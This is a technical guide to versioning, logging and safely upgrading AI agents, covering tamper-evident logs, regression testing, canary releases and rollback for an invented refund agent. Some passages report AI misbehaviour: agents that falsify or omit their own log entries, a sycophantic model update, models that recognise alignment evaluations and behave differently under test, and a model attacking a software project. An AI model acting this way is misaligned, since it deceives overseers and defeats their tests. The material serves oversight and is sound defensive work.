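The description should still include every setting that can affect the output, even those the operator leaves at their defaults, along with the provider, address, identifier and fallback model that OWASP's draft already requires. A manifest that listed only the settings its author had chosen would not have shown Anthropic's reduction of the default reasoning effort in March 2026. An operator that writes "effort: high" has a record of its choice and, if the service applies the setting, keeps that effort level when the default changes.

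The record of each action should include the identifier that the provider returns, because a fallback model may answer only one call. OWASP has moved this requirement from its chapter on models to its chapter on logging. *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (RicoKomenda, 2026) numbers it 12.1.8 and lists immutable records of model changes as 12.7.3.

FINOS's *AI model version pinning* adds to the record the operator's reasons for selecting this version, its results in the first validation, the findings of later evaluations and the date of the next review. The operator can also store the results of regular statistical checks on the model's behaviour.

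### Tasks in progress when a change lands

A refund conversation can stay open for days while staff review photographs of a broken lamp. If the operator changes the agent in the meantime, the conversation can finish under the old configuration, switch to the new one, or stop and start again. Switching is the hardest to audit because the model may act on a promise it made under a different policy.

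Several companies now host the whole agent and let each task finish under the configuration it began with. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines an agent as a model, a system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills, and a session as a running instance of that agent. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Agent*, a reference page for a similar service, each update adds one to the agent's version number, and a session keeps using the version that was current when it began.

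Anthropic's service lets the operator choose the agent version for each session. In *Managed Agents tutorial*, Nowicki (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that assigns support tickets to four teams. Version 1 assigned 19 of 20 test tickets correctly. Version 2 added a rule about tickets that mention API usage, and it assigned two of the five billing tickets correctly, down from four with version 1. Nowicki reversed the change by starting new sessions with version 1, which remained unaltered on the server.

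Any API key in an agent's workspace can create a new version of the agent, and Anthropic's service has no approval step for this. Software that requests the agent without specifying a version gets the newest one in its next session. Nowicki therefore recommends that production software always specify a version, and that the operator put the version number under change control. Staff can then create versions freely, but none reaches customers until a reviewer approves the new number.

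Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes a similar arrangement with an editable working copy, fixed snapshots and aliases such as "production". An operator can move an alias to another snapshot, so the action record should contain the snapshot's own name.

A version number covers less than a manifest. Anthropic's service treats a session's environment and the agent's memory stores as separate resources. The configuration lists an MCP server only by name and address, so the courier can rewrite a tool description on its server without changing the version number.

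The lock also has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, an operator can replace a session's tools and MCP servers partway through without creating a new version. The operator can also start a session with a different model, system prompt or skills than the numbered version specifies. Two sessions of "version 7" could therefore run on different models. The safest record is the configuration the session actually used, with a new digest whenever it changes.

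Locking sessions to the version they started on is a problem when that version is dangerous. If version 7 leaks addresses and version 8 fixes the leak, sessions that began under version 7 keep leaking. On Alibaba Cloud, archiving the agent prevents new sessions but does not stop open ones, so the operator has to find and interrupt each one.

The lock doesn't cover permissions in outside systems either. If the payment company lowers the refund limit from $200 to $100, the new limit applies immediately to every session, and a $150 refund that the agent has already promised will fail.

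When old and new versions run side by side, OWASP's April draft requires separate session state, caches and retrieval indices for each at Level 2. Otherwise the new version could change data that the old version reads, and the old version's manifest would no longer explain its behaviour.

Finally, the operator should export the evidence before tidying up. Deleting a session on Anthropic's service permanently removes its record and its events.

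### The record of a change

A manifest describes a configuration, and a change record explains how one configuration replaced another. The change record needs at least seven fields, filled in here for the courier's new tool description.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Noticed 9 June, 09:12; in force 10 June, 14:35 |
| Actor | Courier wrote the new text; the retailer's tools engineer accepted it |
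| Reason | Courier now reports damage separately |
| Before | Configuration 5d27 |
| After | Configuration b8e1 |
| Tests | 300 old requests replayed, 2 different outcomes, both reviewed; digest of the results file |
| Approval | Head of refunds, with a signature over b8e1 |

The approver signs the digest of the new configuration because a note such as "tool change approved" could apply to any tool change. If someone edits the description again between approval and release, the digest is no longer b8e1 and the signature does not cover the new configuration. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly recommend a signature that binds the approver to a specific action.

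The "before" entry can be wrong when two people edit at the same time. Suppose two managers both open version 7, and the first saves version 8. On Alibaba Cloud, the second manager's update must include the number of the version it started from, and the service rejects the update because version 7 is no longer current. BigModel, the developer platform of the Chinese company Zhipu, makes this check optional. If the second manager's software leaves the number out, the update overwrites the first manager's settings, and a change record that lists version 7 as the "before" version is wrong.

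AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends that every version include a description, an author and a reference to the evaluation results. It also advises teams to mark one version as known to be good. The version just before a faulty one may have been released only an hour earlier, too recently for teams to know whether it is reliable.

When a provider changes a hosted model without notice, the operator does not know exactly when the change happened, who made it or why. The record should then give a range of dates, such as "between the checks of 2 June and 9 June", and leave the reason blank, because a later reader would mistake a guess for evidence.

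### Hash chains

Manifests, action records and change records are only useful in a dispute if nobody can rewrite them afterwards. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable by including in each entry the digest of the one before:

*e*ᵢ = (content of entry *i*, *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁))

A log might record three refunds, for $60, $25 and $180. If someone changes the first amount to $600, the digest of entry 1 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Correcting that copy changes the digest of entry 2, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3. The forger has to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit.

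A computer can do that in seconds even for a long log, so the chain protects the log only if someone other than the forger holds a recent digest. If the auditor saved the digest of entry 3 last Friday, the digest in the rewritten chain will not match it. A saved digest also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. If the forger deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and only someone who has kept a trace of the third can tell that it existed.

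Hash chains are inefficient for checking a single entry. To show that the first of a million entries leads to the saved digest, the operator has to hand over all the entries after it, including other customers' refunds.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof by combining digests in pairs. With eight entries, whose digests are *d*₁ to *d*₈, the software builds it as follows:

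1. Combine neighbouring digests: *d*₁₂ = *H*(*d*₁, *d*₂), and likewise *d*₃₄, *d*₅₆ and *d*₇₈.
2. Combine those results in pairs: *d*₁₋₄ = *H*(*d*₁₂, *d*₃₄) and *d*₅₋₈ = *H*(*d*₅₆, *d*₇₈).
3. Combine the last two into the root: *R* = *H*(*d*₁₋₄, *d*₅₋₈).

The root depends on every entry. Suppose an auditor holds *R* and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator provides entry 3 and an inclusion proof consisting of *d*₄, *d*₁₂ and *d*₅₋₈. The auditor computes *d*₃ from the entry, then combines *d*₃ with *d*₄ to get *d*₃₄, *d*₃₄ with *d*₁₂ to get *d*₁₋₄, and *d*₁₋₄ with *d*₅₋₈. If the result equals *R*, the auditor has confirmed, without seeing the other seven entries, that entry 3 was in the log when the software computed the root.

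The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Nineteen levels hold only 524,288 entries, while twenty hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A proof for a log of one million entries therefore needs at most 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The figure is "about 20" because a million entries do not quite fill the tree, so in the usual construction some of the last entries have shorter paths.

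The same method works for the refund agent's knowledge. If the operator uses the root of a Merkle tree as the digest of the passage index, 14 digests are enough to prove that a particular passage on damaged goods was among the 12,000 on the day of the refund (2¹⁴ = 16,384). The customer's lawyer could check this without seeing the rest of the index.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries:

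*R*₆ = *H*(*d*₁₋₄, *d*₅₆)

The log now has eight entries, and the operator provides *d*₁₋₄, *d*₅₆ and *d*₇₈. The auditor first combines *d*₁₋₄ with *d*₅₆ and checks that the result is the saved *R*₆. The auditor then combines *d*₅₆ with *d*₇₈, combines *d*₁₋₄ with that result, and checks that the final result is the new root. Both calculations use the same digests for the first six entries, so those entries cannot have changed. If the operator had altered entry 2, no *d*₁₋₄ could satisfy both checks unless someone had found two different inputs with the same digest, which is infeasible for SHA-256.

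Merkle trees also reduce the cost of depositing evidence with an outsider, because one root covers many entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches, compute a root *M*ₜ for each batch, and link it to the previous one:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

They then publish *R*ₜ on a public blockchain. In their tests, the full system added a median of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry. Publishing a root for every 100 entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. On simulated workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history they tried and raised no false alarms.

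If a root is published for every batch of 100 entries, an intruder who takes over the machine could still rewrite up to 99 recent entries that no published root covers. Smaller batches reduce that number but cost more.

### Transparency logs and outside witnesses

A public transparency log is an append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can query. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A company running such a log could still cheat by keeping two versions and showing the auditor one with a $60 refund and the tax office one with a $160 refund. Each version would pass every inclusion and consistency test, because each is a valid tree.

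Outside witnesses make it harder for a company to show different versions of its log to different parties. A witness is an independent organisation that signs a log's latest root after checking that it is consistent with the last root the witness signed. If the auditor and the tax office both insist on signatures from the same witnesses, the company can't give them different trees without a witness noticing or colluding.

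In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes a general design for such services, known as SCITT. An issuer signs a statement, such as a bill of materials or a test report, and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log, and returns a receipt that contains an inclusion proof. Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

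The retailer could register each signed manifest in this way, submitting a digest instead of the full text so that it would not have to publish its system prompt. If it later produced a different manifest for the day of the lamp refund, it would have no receipt from that day for that manifest.

Birkholz and colleagues designed SCITT for software supply chains, but they write that it can apply to other kinds of supply chain. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) found no SCITT working group draft that covers the tool calls of AI agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a separate proposal, sets out a log format for agents with SHA-256 hash chains and optional signatures. It is an individual draft that expires in February 2027, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

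Not every operator needs a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies already agree on an auditor, they suggest a transparency log or a timestamping service, which may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They see a case for a blockchain when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. Even then, the blockchain holds only the roots, so someone has to store the entries and provide them on request.

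Keeping the content separate also helps with privacy. In the same design, the log holds digests, while the full records are stored elsewhere, each encrypted under its own key. An auditor investigating three refunds out of a thousand gets only the keys to those three records. This also makes it easier to delete personal data without breaking the chain.

### Missing and false entries

A log proves what someone entered, but not that they entered everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. SCITT has the same limit, since issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. Birkholz and colleagues advise people who rely on these statements to reject any that lack a receipt from a service they trust. This advice works for manifests, because the retailer has to produce one to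 defend a refund, but it does not help with an action that nobody mentions.

Who writes the log therefore matters more than the cryptography. An agent that can write to its own log can leave out a refund or invent an approval, and the hash chain will preserve the false record, as it did in the experiment Zhao cites. Figuera points out that when an attacker has hijacked an agent, the code that misbehaves also writes the log.

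One remedy is to put a separate program between the agent and its tools. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy that checks every tool call against a signed list of permitted actions, blocks calls that aren't on it, and logs both allowed and blocked calls. It periodically secures the log with qualified timestamps, which come from outside providers that EU law recognises. The paper gives a plan for measuring the proxy's performance but no results. The proxy must also be the only route to the tools. If the refund agent holds the payment company's key itself, it can call the company directly and leave no entry in the log, so the proxy should hold the key.

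The operator still controls a proxy and could switch it off. In Figuera's design, called Sello, the service that receives the call writes the record instead. The payment company would sign a receipt containing digests of the request and response, the outcome and the time, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a log with outside witnesses. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a receipt, because neither has the payment company's signing key.

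Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no outside service produces no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to adopt the scheme. For refunds, the payment company's ordinary transaction records can partly substitute for receipts, and an auditor can compare them with the agent's log to look for missing entries.

Hardware attestation addresses a different weakness, that an intruder or a dishonest operator may replace the recording software. NIST, as quoted by Birkholz and colleagues, defines it as a digital signature over a set of measurements stored securely in hardware, which the requester then validates. The measurements are typically digests of the software that the machine loaded. Signed statements, such as those about a build, are also called attestations.

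Suppose the retailer's recorder runs on a machine with a suitable chip. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements, so the machine cannot reuse an old answer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurements with the digest of the approved recorder. A substitute that skipped every refund above $100 would have a different digest. A build attestation can link the approved digest to source code that the auditor has read.

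This is only a partial remedy. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an intruder who exploits a bug after the software has loaded may leave the measurements unchanged. The measurements also don't cover the hosted model. The recorder misses actions that reach the payment company by another route. Even an approved recorder will log "delivered" for a broken lamp if the courier's tool returns that.

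## Testing, approving and reversing a model upgrade

Suppose a provider hosts the model behind the invented refund agent and releases a successor, and the retailer wants to switch. Switching takes a one-line change to the settings, but the new model may handle a refund request for a broken lamp differently in a small share of conversations, and the operator needs to find those cases before customers do. The usual procedure has six steps, each of which should leave a record that an outsider can check.

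| Step | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Fixes the old configuration and the candidate | A signed manifest of each |
| Compare | Runs both on the same tasks | Digest of the task set, all outputs, and the model identifiers that the provider returned |
| Examine | Reads the cases that got worse | List of negative flips, with a reviewer's verdict on each |
| Approve | Judges the candidate against thresholds set beforehand | Signature over the candidate's digest, and the reason for any override |
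| Release to a few | Sends a small share of traffic to the candidate | Start and end times, number of conversations, measurements and alerts |
| Widen or roll back | Extends the release or restores the old configuration | The decision, its reason and any corrective actions |

### Freezing both configurations

The two manifests should differ only in the model. If the team also rewrites the instructions, it cannot tell which change caused a test to fail.

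However, a prompt written for the old model may not suit the new one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) says this coupling complicates any comparison, because a poor prompt can make a good model look bad. The operator can test two candidates, one with the old instructions and one with revised ones, each under its own digest. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a team that keeps separate baseline results for each model and runs its full test suite before any migration.

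### Running both models on the same tasks

The retailer could build its test set from 1,000 past requests, including damaged goods, late parcels, attempted fraud and cases the agent once got wrong. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends freezing such a set and running it automatically whenever the model, prompt templates or retrieval ranking change. The tests must not pay out real money, so the operator connects both models to stand-ins for the tools. The simplest stand-in returns the answer the real tool gave when the request was first handled.

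Recorded answers don't cover actions that the old model never took. If the old model refunded a customer without checking the parcel, there is no recorded tracking result for a new model that checks first. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, measured a similar problem with programs that choose which part of a screenshot a model sees before it clicks. They gave new models the image crops that an old model had chosen. When the target was outside every zoomed crop, the new models clicked correctly in at most 8.9% of cases, compared with 20.8% to 44.8% when they chose their own crops for the same tasks. Working test versions of the tools can respond to new actions but take more effort to build.

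The scoring should depend on what the agent does, since two differently worded emails can accompany the same correct refund. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for agents that propose repairs in process plants. It advises replaying recorded faults on every model update and accepting the update only if an independent checker approves the proposed actions. It also advises treating the output format as a contract, because a model update is more likely to break the format than to worsen the reasoning. In the refund agent's case, the refund fails if the software cannot read the payment instruction.

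### Telling drift from ordinary variation

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested what happens when an operator replaces only the model. They ran one agent on three open-weight models from different developers: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent's persona described it as strict about rules, and its memory contained three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners.

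The team took 96 test items from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance. They covered 12 regulated domains under four levels or kinds of pressure: none, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule did not apply. Each combination appeared with and without an explicit order to comply. Every model worked through every item five times in each of four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the agent with its persona and memory.
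- **Reload:** the same configuration in a fresh session, to measure ordinary variation.
- **Naked:** no persona or memory, although the role and rules of the scenario remained.
- **Anchored:** the baseline plus a notice that the backend had changed and an instruction to keep to established principles.

This gives 3 × 4 × 96 × 5 = 5,760 runs. In each run, the software first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then presented the scenario with a choice of actions and finally challenged the agent's choice. A separate model scored the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

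Let *c* be the share of runs that comply after the challenge. The test for drift compares two quantities:

Δ = *c*(new model) − *c*(old model)

*V* = |*c*(baseline) − *c*(reload)|

The team reports drift if the 95% confidence interval for Δ excludes zero and the size of Δ exceeds *V*. The interval comes from resampling the results 10,000 times.

At baseline, GLM complied in 93.8% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and Gemma in 97.1%. Reloading the same model changed its rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, which was within the range expected by chance for all three.

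| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95% interval | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 | Yes |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 | Yes |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 | Not detected |

The result for Gemma and DeepSeek is fragile, because its interval barely excludes zero and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result for GLM and DeepSeek does not show that they behave alike, because its interval includes a gap of 3.5 points. Even models with the same compliance rate can break the rules in different scenarios.

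Asking the agent about its intentions revealed none of this. Every run in every condition scored 4 or 5 for stated commitment, yet at baseline GLM then broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. If the retailer asks its upgraded agent whether it still follows the refund policy, a yes is very weak evidence that it does. A more specific question might have distinguished the models better, but Kang and colleagues did not try one.

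The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, moving it from the lowest of the three models to the highest, and had no detectable effect on the other two. An operator choosing between models should therefore test each one with the agent's own instructions and memory loaded. The anchoring notice made no significant difference to any model. The study used multiple-choice decisions and models from three families, so its figures may not apply to successive versions of one model.

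### Negative flips

Suppose the retailer runs both models on its 1,000 tasks. The old model passes 900 and the new one passes 920.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| **Old model fails** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The net gain is 2 percentage points, but it combines 70 improvements with 50 negative flips, which are tasks that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as a share of the tasks that the old model got right:

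50 / 900 = 5.6%

Dividing by all 1,000 tasks would give 5.0%, so a test report has to specify the denominator.

McNemar's test checks whether the net gain could be due to chance. It uses only the tasks on which the two models disagree:

(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 400 / 120 = 3.33

If the models were equally good, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons. The retailer's result is only 3.33, so it has no firm evidence that the new model is better overall. The test does not measure harm. If the upgrade broke 60 tasks and fixed 60 others, the statistic would be zero.

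Someone therefore has to read the flips. Perhaps 30 of the 50 involve a missing order number in the email, in 15 the agent passes an easy case to staff, and in five it refuses a refund that the policy requires. Those five might be reason enough to reject the upgrade. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a release process that promotes or discards each candidate based mainly on its flips in both directions.

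Real upgrades show the same mixture. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The average score rose in six of their nine comparisons, but in those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. They chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, so an operator should not expect the same rates on refunds.

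The scoring rule can also determine whether an upgrade looks like a regression. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small departures from the required format. The larger drop would apply to software that reads the output automatically.

### How many runs are enough

A single run of each task is a poor guide to which tasks have changed. Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each model and found 175 negative flips across their nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions by the 50-run standard, which identified 202 in total, so the single runs missed more than half. Zhang and colleagues found that outcomes differed on up to 17.4% of tasks between two models and on up to 10.4% between repeated runs of one model.

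Repeating only the 120 tasks that flipped would save the retailer money, but it would miss tasks that had become worse and happened to pass the first time. Running every task once per model and then repeating those 120 tasks 20 times on each model takes 6,800 runs, compared with 40,000 for repeating everything, and would remove most of the false alarms. It is safer, though, to repeat every task in which a mistake would be expensive, whether or not it flipped, and to accept single runs for the rest.

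The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the rate of a failure that never occurred in testing. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the candidate completes 300 test refunds without paying anyone twice, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate of double payments is below about 1%. At 2,000 refunds a week, that still allows up to about 20 double payments a week. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a double payment.

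The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble real requests. For failures the operator cannot tolerate, a limit outside the model gives better assurance than any number of tests. The payment company's $200 cap, for example, applies whichever model sends the instruction.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

If software could detect likely negative flips as requests arrive, the operator could send those requests to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would make this possible in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus one larger jump in capability. They used multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming tasks, and compared the new model's confidence in its own answer with several measures of how far the old and new models disagreed.

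No signal worked best on every type of task. Confidence was strongest for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures of disagreement helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. Some of the success also depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly. On one large multiple-choice benchmark, confidence ranked a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time with that knowledge and 59% to 63% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

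Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. Of three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Most operators of hosted models also can't use the method, because several of the signals require access to the model's internal values. It stops working once the provider retires the old model.

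### Approval and overrides

The operator should set the thresholds for approving an upgrade before seeing the test results. Otherwise, the team that wants the upgrade can choose thresholds that the new model already meets. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose writing the thresholds into a "production contract", with a separate threshold for each category of risk and a gate that blocks the upgrade if any category fails. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its functional tests, produce valid output every time and commit no security violations. If the results were averaged into a single score, gains in some categories could offset a failure in another.

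They tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand through the public web interface. Structured output changed more between models than database and login code did, a difference that an overall score might have hidden. They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how many runs are enough. Five clean runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so a trial of this size can reveal problems but is too small to certify an upgrade.

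Zhou recommends having different people build and test a feature, and deciding in advance which results block a release. OWASP's April draft permits documented overrides of failed tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj, writing about banks, propose suspending an agent as soon as its model version changes and reinstating it only after it passes validation again, with no waiver for the upper two of their three risk tiers. They tested their wider scheme on 17 simulated agents with artificial data but did not simulate a version change, so the test gives no evidence of how long suspensions would last or what they would cost.

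A rule for the refund agent could combine the two approaches by letting the head of refunds override a failed tone test but letting nobody override a failed payment test. An override should list the failed tests, explain the decision, expire on a fixed date and come from someone who did not build the candidate.

Good scores can also lead a company to set aside a warning from people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) says that offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The staged release missed the fault because OpenAI had no release test for flattery and none of its other measurements covered it. OpenAI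 completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

### When the model suspects a test

All of this evidence depends on the model behaving in tests as it does at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would act against its developers' or users' intentions.

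A pass is weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Comparisons between versions are also less reliable, since a new model may score higher only because it recognises more of the tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed a scenario where Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested, so the attack rate alone cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

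These scenarios were unusual. A replay of ordinary refund requests gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test, and suspicion does not always change its behaviour. But a model can easily recognise customers called "Test User" and card numbers made entirely of zeros as test data, so the operator should use realistic records with the personal details replaced. The operator can also search the test transcripts for remarks about being tested and report the results with and without those runs. A low count of such remarks is only mildly reassuring, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

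Live traffic is a better check. In a shadow deployment, which Zhou recommends for high-risk uses, the new model receives real requests alongside the existing process, and the operator records its output without acting on it. For the refund agent, the new model would propose refunds while the old model continued to issue them. This method works less well in long conversations, because the customer is replying to the old model's messages.

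### Releasing to a small share of traffic

The next step, often called a canary release, lets the candidate act for a few customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places this step after the candidate passes the offline tests and before it becomes the permanent configuration. The paper requires a stop condition and an explicit authority to stop, and the operator should settle both beforehand. The candidate must not modify itself during the trial, because it would then no longer be the configuration that passed the tests.

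Recommended sizes vary. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes starting with 1% to 5% of traffic, while *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5% to 10% for prompt changes, with 24 to 48 hours of monitoring before the operator widens the release. These are working rules rather than experimental results, and a smaller agent needs longer. If the refund agent has 2,000 conversations a day, 5% of traffic for two days is 200 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 500 would have a 67% chance of not appearing at all:

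(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

A short trial mainly limits how many customers a common fault can reach. The operator can also limit the damage per customer by restricting what the candidate may do. For example, the candidate might issue refunds of up to $50 by itself and pass larger ones to staff. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but calls for transaction controls where tools have serious consequences.

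Some stop conditions can be automatic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls. If the old model issues 12 refunds per 100 conversations and the candidate issues 25, software can halt the trial before anyone reads a transcript. Complaints arrive more slowly, so a two-day trial would miss a complaint from a customer who notices a wrong refund on next month's card statement.

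The operator then widens the release in stages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose developers began with replays that no user saw, moved to a low-traffic trial with immediate fallback, and then expanded by region and language. They kept the previous system available throughout. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites Ponduru's recommendation for an independent review between the canary and the wider release. The reviewer can then compare the candidate's failure rate in the tests with its rate among real customers. A large gap may mean that the test set was unrepresentative or that the model behaved differently under test.

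### What a rollback must restore

Switching back to the old model's name is only part of a rollback. If the team had revised the instructions for the new model, the old model would now run with a prompt that nobody had tested on it. A complete rollback restores:

- the old model, with its original settings and fallback model;
- the instructions, agent software and tool definitions from the same manifest;
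- the passage index together with the embedding model that produced it, since vectors from two embedding models are not comparable;
- the memory as it stood before the upgrade, or a reviewed version of it, because the new model may have written notes that mislead the old one.

The operator should then check the configuration digest against the old manifest. The digest does not cover a hosted model's weights, so the operator should also rerun part of the test set. Some services keep conversations that began under the new version on that version until they end, so the operator should decide separately how to handle them.

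Permissions are an exception. If the retailer revoked a leaked payment key during the trial, restoring last week's access would make the stolen key work again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier state can also revive authority that the agent has already used, causing it to repeat actions. Suppose a manager approves one $180 refund, the agent pays it, and the operator then restores the agent's state from just before the payment. The agent may find an unused approval and pay again. Before any task resumes, the software should check the payment company's records for payments already made.

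### What a rollback cannot undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information in its context and the changes it has made in the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the outside changes may be irreversible. Rolling back the model affects only future decisions. The table applies this distinction to actions the refund agent might have taken under a faulty model.

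| Action under the faulty model | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up an order | None needed | A line in the log |
| Opened an unnecessary case | Close it | Some wasted staff time |
| Refused a valid refund | Pay it and apologise | The delay, and perhaps a lost customer |
| Paid too much | Ask for the money back | A loss if the customer refuses |
| Emailed an address to the wrong person | Report it and ask for deletion | The disclosure |

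These remedies, called compensating actions, counteract an effect without erasing it, and some effects have no adequate compensation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not prove that a disclosure has been undone.

The operator first has to find the affected customers. Searching the action records for the candidate's digest returns each refund, email and refusal made under it. Without those records, the retailer would have to guess from dates, which is unreliable when both versions ran side by side. Research on agents has largely neglected rollback, and only 27 of the 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents* described any mechanism for it.

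### When the provider retires the old model

An operator can reject an upgrade only while the old model remains available. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released ones. Preview models from OpenAI or Google may get only two weeks. Requests to a retired model fail after its shutdown date, including those to Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic has committed to preserving their weights.

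Many developers do not replace a retired model before it is shut down. Kim examined public code changes on GitHub that moved applications away from retired models and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown. This overstates the number of failures, because some of the changes only tidied up unused code. In a hand-checked sample of late changes, 40% were repairs to a working product. Developers tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Moving off that service required developers to rewrite code rather than change a model name, which may also have encouraged them to plan.

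In about 8% of the genuine migrations in the sample, the application hid the error from its users. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A refund agent that responded to every error with a polite apology could similarly fail unnoticed for weeks, so the operator should set an alert for failed model calls.

Even fewer of the code changes, only 4.5%, mentioned an evaluation or regression suite in their description, although some teams may have tested without saying so. Cost is one likely reason. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* reports forced migrations about once a year, each affecting every product built on the retired model, and describes manual evaluation as prohibitively expensive in the time available. Agents also take more work to move to a new model. Kim found that applications with tools or agents added a median of 63 lines of code, compared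 with six for those that only send prompts.

Tests that use fewer model requests may help, but the evidence is limited. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, replaying stored views took about half as many model requests as a full retest, and decisions based on replay alone did at least as well as those based on replay plus a partial retest of each skill. However, no program clearly changed from helpful to harmful between the models they compared, so the study could not show whether replay would catch such a change.

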